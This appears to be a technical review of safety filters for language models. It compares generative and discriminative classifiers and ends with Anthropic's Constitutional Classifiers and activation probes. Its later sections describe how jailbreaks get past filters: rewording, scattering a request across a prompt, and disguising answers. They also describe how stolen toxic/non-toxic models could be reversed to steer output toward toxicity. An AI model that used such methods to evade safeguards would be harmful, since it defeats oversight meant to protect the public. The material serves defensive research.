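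Generative classifiers can use adversarial training too. An early version had a reported accuracy of 55 percent under attack on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but an attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 37 percent, less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) then tested a smaller version with an attack based on that one. The smaller version was 72.3 percent accurate under attack, compared with 70.2 percent for a discriminative classifier, and its lead grew when the attack could make larger changes than those used in training. On normal images it was less accurate, at 88.1 percent compared with 90.8 percent.

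The 2-point lead is weak evidence that classifying with Bayes' rule improves robustness. Yin's classifier has one network per class, and each learns to distinguish that class from attacked images of the others. That is a discriminative task, even though Yin interprets the networks' outputs as likelihoods.

### Proofs for diffusion classifiers

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) took a different approach that needs no training on attacks. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The classifier adds noise to an image many times, has the model restore it under each label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. The error stands in for the log-likelihood, so this is a generative classifier. But Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that defences like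 this take so much computation that they are difficult to test fully under strong attacks. Good results against existing attacks may therefore overstate their robustness.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, assessed robustness by proof instead of testing. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change up to a given size can alter the label. Their classifier was 91.2 percent accurate on normal CIFAR-10 images and had certified accuracies of 82.2, 70.7 and 54.5 percent for changes of size 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These changes are small, since one of size 0.5 could shift every colour value in the image by only about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

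The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote:

certified size = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90 to 10 percent, no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the result. The vote changes only gradually as an attacker alters the image, because the noisy copies of the old and new images overlap heavily.

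### Bayes' rule or noise?

The smoothing formula holds for any classifier, including a discriminative one. The previous best method used a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies and an ordinary discriminative classifier to label them. Without Bayes' rule, it reached most of the certified accuracy that Chen, Dong and colleagues later achieved, falling short by 4 to 6 points. That gap is decent evidence that comparing likelihoods helps, but their classifier was also 3.6 points more accurate on normal images, which could explain much of the gain.

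Other work also suggests that noise removal accounts for most of the robustness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *DiffSmooth* that earlier researchers obtained certified robustness for a standard classifier by first cleaning its images with a diffusion model. DiffSmooth adds a smoothing step after the cleaning to strengthen classifiers that already have robust training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness from classifiers trained on a diffusion model's internal features, without adversarial training.

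*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2026) tests a generative classifier built on a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which turns an image into tokens and learns to predict them from coarse to fine rather than learning to remove noise. The table shows its accuracy on 100 classes of photographs, on sketches, and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other classifiers tend to get wrong.

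| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 45.5% | 2.0% |
| ViT-L/32 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 55.2% | 14.4% |
| Diffusion classifier (generative) | 90.3% | 53.7% | 16.2% |
| VAR classifier (generative) | 89.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% |

The VAR classifier needed 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but was almost 20 points less accurate on sketches. Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that the diffusion classifier's robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from being generative. Their results concern distribution shift, since nobody altered these images to fool the classifiers being tested. The VAR and diffusion models also differ in architecture. A third generative classifier, based on a relative of diffusion models that also learns from noisy images, was only 3.9 percent accurate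 on sketches, although it also did poorly on ordinary photographs.

*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) complicates this explanation. It used a close relative of diffusion models with Bayes' rule to classify images, and found the classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. One difference is that this classifier computed the likelihood of the image itself, whereas later diffusion classifiers average over many noisy copies. The noise added during classification may therefore matter more for robustness than the noise in training.

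### From pixels to words

The VAR classifier is the most like a text filter of these image classifiers, because it adds up the log-probabilities of tokens under each label. It is also sensitive to tiny changes. When Chen, Inouye and Gao added a little noise to an image's features, 69 percent of its tokens changed and its likelihood shifted noticeably, although the image looked almost the same. Averaging over several noisy versions raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 83.3 to 88.3 percent.

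Text has no close equivalent to slightly changing every pixel in an image. "When does the bank close today?" and "Until what hour can I visit my branch this afternoon?" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, while adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. *Text-CRS* (2023) therefore defines an adversarial text by its similarity in meaning to the original. Its guarantees cover replacing words with synonyms and reordering, inserting or deleting words.

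*SAFER* (2020) proves that a classifier's label stays the same under every substitution from a fixed list of synonyms. For a 20-word prompt with five options per word, the proof covers about 95 trillion versions. All of them keep the original sentence structure, so the proof doesn't cover a full rewording.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also applies randomized smoothing to text, using random replacement or hiding of tokens as the noise. Suppose a filter classifies many copies of a prompt, each with a random 90 percent of its tokens hidden, and flags 95 percent of the copies. An attacker who replaces five tokens can affect only the copies that show at least one of them, about 41 percent. At least 54 percent of the copies would still be flagged, so the majority verdict would not change. With six replacements, a majority is no longer guaranteed.

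This protection requires hiding most of the prompt, so each copy of a 20-token prompt would show only about two tokens. If the filter hid 15 percent of the tokens, as LLaDA-Guard does when it estimates likelihoods, a single replacement could affect 85 percent of the copies and there would be no guarantee. The guarantee also applies equally to generative and discriminative filters.

The off-manifold conjecture is harder to defend for text than for images, because a harmful request can be fluent, ordinary language. A generative filter's score is a sum over tokens, so unrelated text can dilute it. Attackers who reword a prompt also don't need to make the change invisible.

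### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs attackers who know the filter and adapt their attacks to it. Even tests described as adaptive can be too weak. Tramèr and colleagues report that nearly all new defences were tested against adaptive attacks by 2020, up from almost none in 2017, yet their own attacks got past all thirteen defences they examined. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each attack has to be designed for a particular defence.

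Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of a generative text filter built from language models. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested their generative classifiers on distribution shifts, and Kasa and colleagues used random token noise. The best-known red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get harmful answers past a filter, involve discriminative filters.

The closest evidence comes from spam filtering, where naive Bayes was a standard method. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma describe naive Bayes as well known to be fragile, and cite research that made it more secure by modeling the attacker's strategy. Its fragility is a reason for caution, but naive Bayes ignores word order, so its failures don't show how well a class-conditional language model would hold up under attack.

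As in the comparisons without attackers, both kinds of filter should start from the same pretrained model and have the same false-positive rate. Each should also face attacks designed specifically against it. In the deep Bayes experiments, attacks designed for one kind of classifier often failed on the other, so a shared set of attacks could favour the filter it wasn't designed for. An attack should count as a success only if the language model then gives a harmful answer. If a filter uses random sampling, the test should run it more than once on each input, since GBZ had a 5 to 10 percent chance of mislabelling an unaltered image on each try.

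## Toxic and non-toxic language models combined by Bayes' rule

A generative safety filter needs a language model of harmful text and one of harmless text. Researchers built such pairs in 2020 and 2021, mainly to steer what a larger model writes rather than to block finished texts. The closest to a filter is GeDi, a single class-conditional language model with 345 million parameters. In *GeDi* (2020), Krause, Gotmare and colleagues fine-tuned it on online comments, half of them toxic, each starting with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker. They then used it to guide GPT-2 XL, a general language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

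### Scoring every possible next word

At each step, GeDi processes the text so far under both markers, and each pass gives a probability for every possible next token. For each of these tokens, GeDi takes the difference between the two log-probabilities and adds it to the differences for the tokens already written, which gives the log-likelihood ratio. It saves its intermediate results, so each pass only processes the newest token.

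Bayes' rule then gives a class probability for every candidate token:

log-odds of non-toxic = prior log-odds + (α / t) × (log P(text | non-toxic) − log P(text | toxic))

Here the text is everything written so far plus the candidate, t is the text's length in tokens, and α is a scale learned during training. Dividing by t is the length correction described earlier, and α makes up for some of the evidence that the division removes.

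Suppose the text so far is "You are such a", and those words are equally likely after either marker. With invented figures, "friend" has a probability of 0.02 after the non-toxic marker and 0.004 after the toxic one, so its term is +1.6. "Idiot" has probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.05, so its term is −4.6. If α is 5 and the prior is even, α / t equals 1 at the fifth token. Adding "friend" then gives the text a 0.83 probability of being non-toxic, and adding "idiot" gives it a probability of 0.01. At the fiftieth token, α / t is 0.1, and the same two words would give probabilities of 0.54 and 0.39.

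To steer GPT-2, GeDi multiplies GPT-2's probability for each candidate by the candidate's class probability raised to the power of 30, and rescales the results so they add up to one. The large exponent keeps the steering strong in long texts. At the fiftieth token, the class probability for "friend" is only 1.4 times that for "idiot", but raising both to the 30th power increases the ratio to more than 20,000. GeDi also removes many of the candidates with the lowest class probabilities.

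The prior in an early version of GeDi sometimes made the output stop in the middle of a sentence, probably because GeDi could not assign a high probability of being non-toxic to text that might still turn toxic. Krause and colleagues fixed this by setting the prior log-odds of non-toxic text to 2, a probability of 0.88. They chose this value because it improved the output, not as an estimate of how common non-toxic text is.

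GeDi's main advantage is speed when choosing the next token. A discriminative classifier that reads from left to right would need a separate pass for every candidate token, or more than 20,000 passes per step with a typical vocabulary, while GeDi needs two. GeDi loses this advantage when judging a finished text, because it still needs two passes and the discriminative classifier needs only one.

### Less toxic text from GPT-2

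GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself and 0.095 with GeDi. An earlier method, PPLM, which uses a classifier to repeatedly adjust the large model's internal state, took 3.116 seconds. Annotators rated 100 samples from each system for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average toxicity rating fell from 1.45 for GPT-2 alone to 1.17 with GeDi, and ratings of the writing rose slightly. These results are now mostly of historical interest, and they are only indirect evidence about filtering because they measure the toxicity of GPT-2's output, not how many toxic comments GeDi would catch.

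Another experiment by Krause and colleagues is more useful for filter design. They trained class-conditional models on film reviews and had them continue the openings of book chapters. When the models wrote the continuations directly, annotators said that 55 to 65 percent resembled film reviews. When the same models guided GPT-2 through the ratio, the share was 2 to 16 percent. Words typical of film reviews are likely under both labels, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio.

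The same cancellation would help a filter trained on comments from a single forum, provided that both the harmful and harmless texts came from that forum. If the harmful texts came from social media and the harmless ones from a chatbot's logs, the difference in style would not cancel, and the filter would count it as evidence of harm.

### Two separate models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate networks instead of one with two markers. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic comments and another on 1.4 million non-toxic ones. Their rule for the next token is simpler than GeDi's:

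new probability ∝ large model's probability × (P(token | earlier text, non-toxic) / P(token | earlier text, toxic))²

The ratio covers only the candidate token, so this method has no prior, no length correction and no class probability for the whole text. Summing the log ratios over a finished text would give the log-likelihood ratio of a generative filter, with the sign reversed.

The comparison of methods used GPT-2 Large to continue each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the continuations. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 measured their fluency, where lower is better.

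| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic model writing by itself | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| GPT-2 steered away from the toxic model only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, both models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The non-toxic model generating text on its own was little better than GPT-2, although its training data contained no comments that annotators had marked toxic. Contrasting it with the toxic model worked much better. This supports comparing likelihoods under both models over using P(text | harmless) alone, which is how some detectors of unfamiliar text work.

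DExperts also needed little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor, it reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. That is encouraging for an operator with few examples of a new harm, but toxic comments share an obvious vocabulary, so a model might learn much less from a few hundred fraud requests in polite business English.

### One bit in six hundred

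A class-conditional language model can predict text well but classify it poorly. Fetaya and colleagues attribute this to the likelihood loss, which falls very little when the model uses the label.

If a good language model needs about 3 bits per token, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, a 200-token prompt carries about 600 bits. If half of the training texts are harmful, a perfect model that isn't given the label assigns each text the average of its probabilities under the two labels, which is at least half of the larger one. A model given the label can therefore assign a text at most twice as much probability, a difference of one bit. Ignoring the label completely would increase the model's loss by at most 1 bit in 600, and predicting ordinary words 0.2 percent better would reduce it by more than that.

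The label helps even less when the classes are unequal in size. If only 1 training text in 100 is harmful, the label can save at most 0.08 bits per text on average. Balancing the classes, as Krause and colleagues did, raises this limit to one bit.

The loss also depends only on the text's probability under the correct label. It does not directly reduce the probability under the wrong label, which matters equally for classification.

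Fetaya and colleagues measured the effect on images. A class-conditional model trained only on likelihood classified 56.8 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2 percent but made the model 2 percent worse at predicting images, as the average number of bits per colour value rose from 3.47 to 3.54. On handwritten digits, where the label is related to much more of the image, the model was already 96.9 percent accurate without the extra loss.

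### Adding the label to the loss

GeDi's training combines the two aims:

loss = λ × (average loss per token of text) + (1 − λ) × (−log P(correct label | text))

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text is toxic from the text's likelihood under the toxic and non-toxic labels. The discriminative loss uses this probability to train the model to raise a text's likelihood under the correct label relative to the wrong one. The weight λ sets how much ordinary likelihood training counts in the total loss, and at λ = 1 the discriminative loss drops out. For toxicity, Krause and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.6.

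Averaging over tokens matters as much as the choice of λ. In the example above, the average text loss is 3 bits per token, and a model that guesses the label has a label loss of 1 bit. With λ = 0.6, the text contributes 1.8 bits and the label 0.4 bits, so the label makes up 18 percent of the loss instead of less than 0.2 percent.

The mixed loss improved classification on all three tasks that Krause and colleagues used to study it, but made text prediction worse. It also improved steering when the labels were subtle. On four news topics, a separate classifier recognised the intended topic in 61 percent of the texts with λ = 1 and 74 percent with λ = 0.8. For toxicity it made no clear difference, with average ratings of 1.13 for λ = 1 and 1.17 for λ = 0.6. One possible reason is that insults and profanity are so much more common in toxic comments that even plain likelihood training learns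 them.

In *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied the two losses one after the other. Their task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the second sentence from the first sentence and the label, then trained it to predict the label using Bayes' rule. Its accuracy on the full SNLI dataset was 82.2 percent, compared with 79.1 percent without the discriminative stage and 80.1 percent without the generative one.

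Ding and colleagues also tried several losses for the discriminative stage. The usual log loss approaches zero once the classifier is confident and correct, but their "infinilog" loss never levels off. With two labels, it is the log-likelihood under the wrong label minus that under the correct one, so training keeps widening the gap even on texts that the classifier already gets right. On SNLI this gave 82.2 percent accuracy, against 80.7 for the log loss. The danger for a safety filter is that log-likelihood ratios that keep growing produce overconfident probabilities. Ding and colleagues did not measure calibration.

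The table compares the generative classifier on SNLI with two discriminative models, RoBERTa and ESIM. RoBERTa is a pretrained encoder. Only ESIM's word representations were pretrained, and the generative classifier also had pretrained word representations. Random guessing gives about 33 percent.

| Training examples per label | Generative, then tuned on labels | ESIM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
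| 5 | 43.5% | 38.4% | 35.1% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 46.7% | 49.3% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 58.2% | 75.9% |
| 1,000 | 64.2% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| All | 82.2% | 87.6% | 91.7% |

The generative classifier did best with up to 100 examples per label, but its accuracy was too low to deploy as a filter. RoBERTa also made only 10 passes over its training data, compared with 35 for the generative classifier, which is a serious disadvantage with 15 examples in total. By 500 examples per label, pretraining mattered far more than the type of classifier.

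Safety filters may be trained on mislabeled data, and Ding and colleagues tested a similar condition by flipping 30 percent of the training labels in a paraphrase dataset. The generative classifier's accuracy fell from 72.9 to 70.0 percent. RoBERTa's fell further, from 87.1 to 76.8 percent, but was still higher.

They also removed 90 percent of the paraphrases from that dataset's training data. The generative classifier then scored 70.2 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for InferSent, another discriminative network without a pretrained language model, and 74.1 percent for RoBERTa. Part of the lead over InferSent probably comes from the prior, because the generative classifier assumed throughout that the classes were equally likely, whereas a discriminative classifier learns the skewed label proportions from its training data. An operator could correct for that skew by adjusting the log-odds.

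### Rewording and the likelihood ratio

The mixed losses train a likelihood ratio to separate labels, which leaves open whether a network would do better with an ordinary classification layer. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested a similar choice in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), using reward models, which score how good an answer is.

They trained each language model in two ways on the same pairs of better and worse answers, with the same loss. One version adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the answer into a score. The other takes its score from a likelihood ratio:

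score = β × (log P(answer | prompt, trained model) − log P(answer | prompt, original model))

Here β is a fixed constant. In a small experiment, the models learned to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both the likelihood ratio and the version with the trained layer ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the version with the trained layer was still perfect, but the likelihood ratio ranked only about 2 percent of pairs correctly, far worse than guessing.

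Next-token probabilities must add up to one, which helps explain this result. If training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer, other words become less likely, including ones such as "Sure" that would fit there. The likelihood ratio can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same thing. The trained layer works on the internal representation, which is often similar for sentences with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and a network with fixed representations, the ratio does no better than chance on tokens missing from the training data.

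The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs that each version ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Trained layer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
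| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The trained layer generalised better to new wording, and the likelihood ratio did better in one of the two tests on new subjects. New wording is the more urgent problem for a filter, because rewording a request is one of the easiest ways to evade a filter. Razin and colleagues also tested a version in which the language model answers whether a response is good, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. This is close to how a guard model writes "unsafe", and their main conclusions about the trained layer also held for this version.

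Like a generative filter, the reward model adds up differences between two log-probabilities for each token. The filter's log-probabilities come from a harmful-text model and a harmless-text model, while the reward model's come from a trained model and its own starting point. The reward model also ranks two answers to the same prompt, so it needs no threshold, and its labels are preferences.

The largest difference is that these likelihood ratios were trained only with a discriminative loss, while a class-conditional model also learns to predict the texts of each class. That could make it less likely to penalise synonyms if its training data contains many ways of making the same request. The results therefore apply most directly to the discriminative part of GeDi's loss and to the second stage of Ding and colleagues' training. They suggest that giving the discriminative loss too much weight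 could make a filter more sensitive to exact wording.

### Running costs and new categories

A filter built from class-conditional models needs one pass per class. With 12 categories of harm and one harmless class, it would process every prompt 13 times, whereas a guard model can choose among the categories in a single pass. The passes can run in parallel, but they can't share computation, because the label comes first and affects the network's representation of every later token. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation for images by using a coarse version of each image to rule out most classes before scoring the rest in full.

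GeDi's topic model handles many classes differently, by putting a topic's name before the text and comparing the markers "true" and "false", so checking one topic takes two passes. After training on four news topics, the model could use a name alone to steer GPT-2 towards topics it hadn't been trained on, such as "space" and "climate". This worked well for short, neutral prompts and less well for longer ones. Nobody seems to have tried it with categories of harm, and a word such as "fraud" describes what an operator wants to block much less precisely than "space" describes a topic.

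Adding a category is simplest when each class has its own network. The operator trains a network on examples of the new harm and leaves the others unchanged, as in the experiments with recurrent networks. This is harder in a design like GeDi, where the classes share weights, so training on a new class can change the scores of the old ones. A discriminative loss also makes training one class depend on the others, since it uses each text's likelihood under the wrong labels. Even with separate networks, the operator has to check that the new scores are comparable with the old ones. A better-trained network may give almost every text a higher likelihood, which would cause texts from other categories to be assigned to its class.

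The token terms can also help a moderator understand a verdict, because they add up exactly to the log-likelihood ratio. In the opening example, the moderator would see that "neighbour's" and "account" supplied most of the evidence. A trained classification layer gives no such breakdown. The terms still need careful reading because they depend on word order. In "pipe bomb", for example, nearly all the evidence appears at "pipe".

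A more serious drawback is that a model of harmful text can write harmful text. In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 with two models, one trained on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. Without steering, about 50 percent of GPT-2's continuations of neutral prompts were positive. Steering raised this to 94 percent, and reversing the sign in the formula lowered it to 4 percent. Anyone who stole the toxic and non-toxic models could likewise reverse the sign to make a larger model more toxic. The added danger is small for toxic comments, but a model trained on detailed answers about weapons would need strong protection.

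The danger depends on the training method. Razin and colleagues trained a likelihood ratio to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, yet the underlying model could not produce a single valid route. A model trained only to separate harmful from harmless text might similarly be poor at writing harmful text. But GeDi and DExperts both include likelihood training, which directly teaches a model to produce such text.

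### Revealing the training data

A filter's training data may include real conversations in which users disclosed private information. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a model to find out whether a particular text was in its training data. *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (Makroo, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares how much various classifiers leak this information on nine text datasets, including one of hate speech.

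They measured the attacks by AUROC, which here is the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random new one. Guessing scores 0.5. The strongest attack in their main comparison trained a second classifier on the target's output probabilities and the texts' correct labels. Averaged over the datasets, it scored 0.81 against the generative label-first classifier, 0.62 against a discriminative encoder and 0.56 against a masked model. The results varied widely between datasets, but the generative classifier was also the most vulnerable to the three simpler attacks they report.

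A generative classifier can leak information about its training texts in two ways. Like any classifier, it may be unusually confident about their labels. It may also give those texts an unusually high likelihood, which an attacker can see if the system returns raw scores. Converting the scores to probabilities cancels P(text), so Makroo and colleagues recommend returning only probabilities. That reduces the leak but doesn't stop it, since the attack that scored 0.81 used probabilities.

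How a classifier computes its answer can affect an attack's success more than what it has memorised. In a separate comparison of the largest models, an attack scored 0.77 against the label-first classifier and 0.55 against the label-last one, which predicts the label in a single pass. When the label-last model instead scored the whole text with each label, the attack reached 0.95. The model had memorised a lot of its training data, but the single pass exposed little of it to the attack.

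These classifiers started from random weights, so the figures may not hold for fine-tuned language models. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes attacking discriminative filters too, using texts near the filter's decision boundary. A second classifier trained on other data is unlikely to be confident about such texts, so if the filter is confident, it has probably memorised them. An operator can limit both kinds of leak by telling users only whether a text was blocked, but this doesn't protect against someone who obtains the model.

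### Comparisons with guard models

The LLaDA-Guard study by Lek and colleagues appears to be the only direct comparison of a generative filter with guard models on harmful prompts. As described earlier, the generative approach did better, though by a much smaller margin on prompts than on answers. Unlike GeDi, which predicts tokens from left to right, LLaDA-Guard fills in hidden tokens. Both use a mixed loss, so LLaDA-Guard's results are not evidence for plain likelihood training.

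LLaDA-Guard's result seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that a trained layer usually did better than a likelihood ratio on data like its training data. This may be because Razin and colleagues trained each version for its intended use, while LLaDA-Guard's fine-tuning favoured scoring text.

No published study appears to compare a left-to-right class-conditional filter such as GeDi with a current guard model on harmful prompts. In the nearest evidence, Kasa and colleagues found that a label-first GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT on CivilComments. That test used online comments rather than harmful prompts, and BERT is much older and smaller than the models behind today's guards.

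## Constitutional Classifiers and other directly trained safety filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provide some of the most detailed public evidence about safety filters in use. They are discriminative classifiers meant to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which mainly targets universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work on most of the harmful questions in a subject. These are much more dangerous than a jailbreak that works on only one question, because someone trying to make a weapon would need many answers.

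### From written rules to labelled examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and permits school chemistry and questions about household products. It also lists harmless topics that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as cooking lessons. Anthropic turns these rules into training data in five steps:

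1. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals, which would otherwise end up labelled as harmful answers.
3. Augmentation multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them into known jailbreak formats, sometimes in combination.
4. Another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques.
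5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless prompts and answers, which they collected from contractors, not from users.

They then fine-tune two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt and predicts a verdict as the next token, like the guard models described earlier. The output classifier has an extra layer that gives a probability of harm after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

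### Scoring an answer as it is written

The output classifier learns to predict, from the beginning of an answer, whether the whole answer is harmful. Its loss has two parts:

loss = λ × (loss for predicting the text) + the sum over all positions of (−log P(correct label | text so far))

Sharma and colleagues include the first part of the loss, the text term, as regularisation, and λ sets its weight. GeDi's loss also has a text term, but in Sharma and colleagues' loss no label comes before the text, so the output classifier is close to pseudo-generative.

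Training on every position is a problem because a harmful answer often begins with harmless words. In use, the system stops an answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so only the highest score matters. The developers therefore start by training on each position's own score and gradually switch to the highest score so far. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system had already shown harmful text before stopping the answer in 117 cases.

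### Jailbreaks, refusals and compute

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten test questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

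One report seemed to succeed only because a deployment error released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak, so the paper's result does not mean the classifiers have a perfect record.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial product. A second, more practical system used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a longer list of harmless topics. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, and increased computation by 23.7 percent. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not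 this second system with its low refusal rate.

The fine-tuned classifiers also stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less than three versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had only instructions or examples in the prompt. This is good evidence for fine-tuning over prompting, but all the filters in the comparison were discriminative.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same amount of data, and detection improved consistently with model size. More training data also helped substantially, and more kinds of augmentation generally helped. In Ng and Jordan's terms, the classifiers had not yet reached their asymptotic error, even though a language model could produce training data in bulk.

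### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in the separate classifiers. Some attacks scattered a harmful request across a longer prompt, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it. It estimates P(harmful | prompt, answer so far).

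This raised the compute required by half, so the developers added a lighter classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones. It can tolerate more false alarms than a filter that blocks, because a false alarm leads only to a second check. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activations Claude computes anyway while it writes. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of production traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system averaged the scores from Haiku and the probe.

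The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Compute, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
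| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 percent to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, and this reduction in added compute is the clearest result in the table.

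The gain in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the final system were only as robust as the two-stage one before it, 198,000 independent attempts would still yield at most one vulnerability about half the time. Even at the rate for the separate classifiers, this would happen about 12 percent of the time. The guarded models and some of the test questions also changed between systems. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe.

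Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the original 0.38 percent. But the older design's refusal rate in the table is only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement probably came from changes other than the new design, such as different rules and thresholds. The two exchange classifiers without a probe refused slightly less traffic than the final system.

### A small classifier on top of a large language model

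Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the language model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that probing every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

In an earlier study from 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested how much accuracy such savings cost. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their probe is a logistic regression:

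P(harmful | text) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the weights adjusted in training, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. The decision is discriminative because the formula does not give the probability of a text under either label. But h comes from a network that learned to predict text, and predicting text well requires distinguishing, for instance, a question about how a poison works from a request to make one. Training the probe therefore only requires finding where such distinctions appear in h.

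The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2 percent as much compute as the main model. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer did better, matching a separate classifier that uses about 25 percent as much. On data like the training data, this one-layer version had a much higher loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The authors suggest that features from a larger model generalise better. If so, learning to predict text helps a filter even when the filter doesn't use Bayes' rule to classify.

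A generative classifier, such as the Gaussian naive Bayes suggested earlier for a new harm with fifty examples, could use the same activations and would need about as much compute as a probe. The developers of the probes described here had thousands of examples per class, which in theory favours training the boundary directly, as they did.

Long texts are a problem for probes, as they are for likelihoods. A probe that averages over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage, and in the 2025 study such probes did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. Taking the highest value of a running average fixed much of the problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and that using maximum scores instead of averages helped there too.

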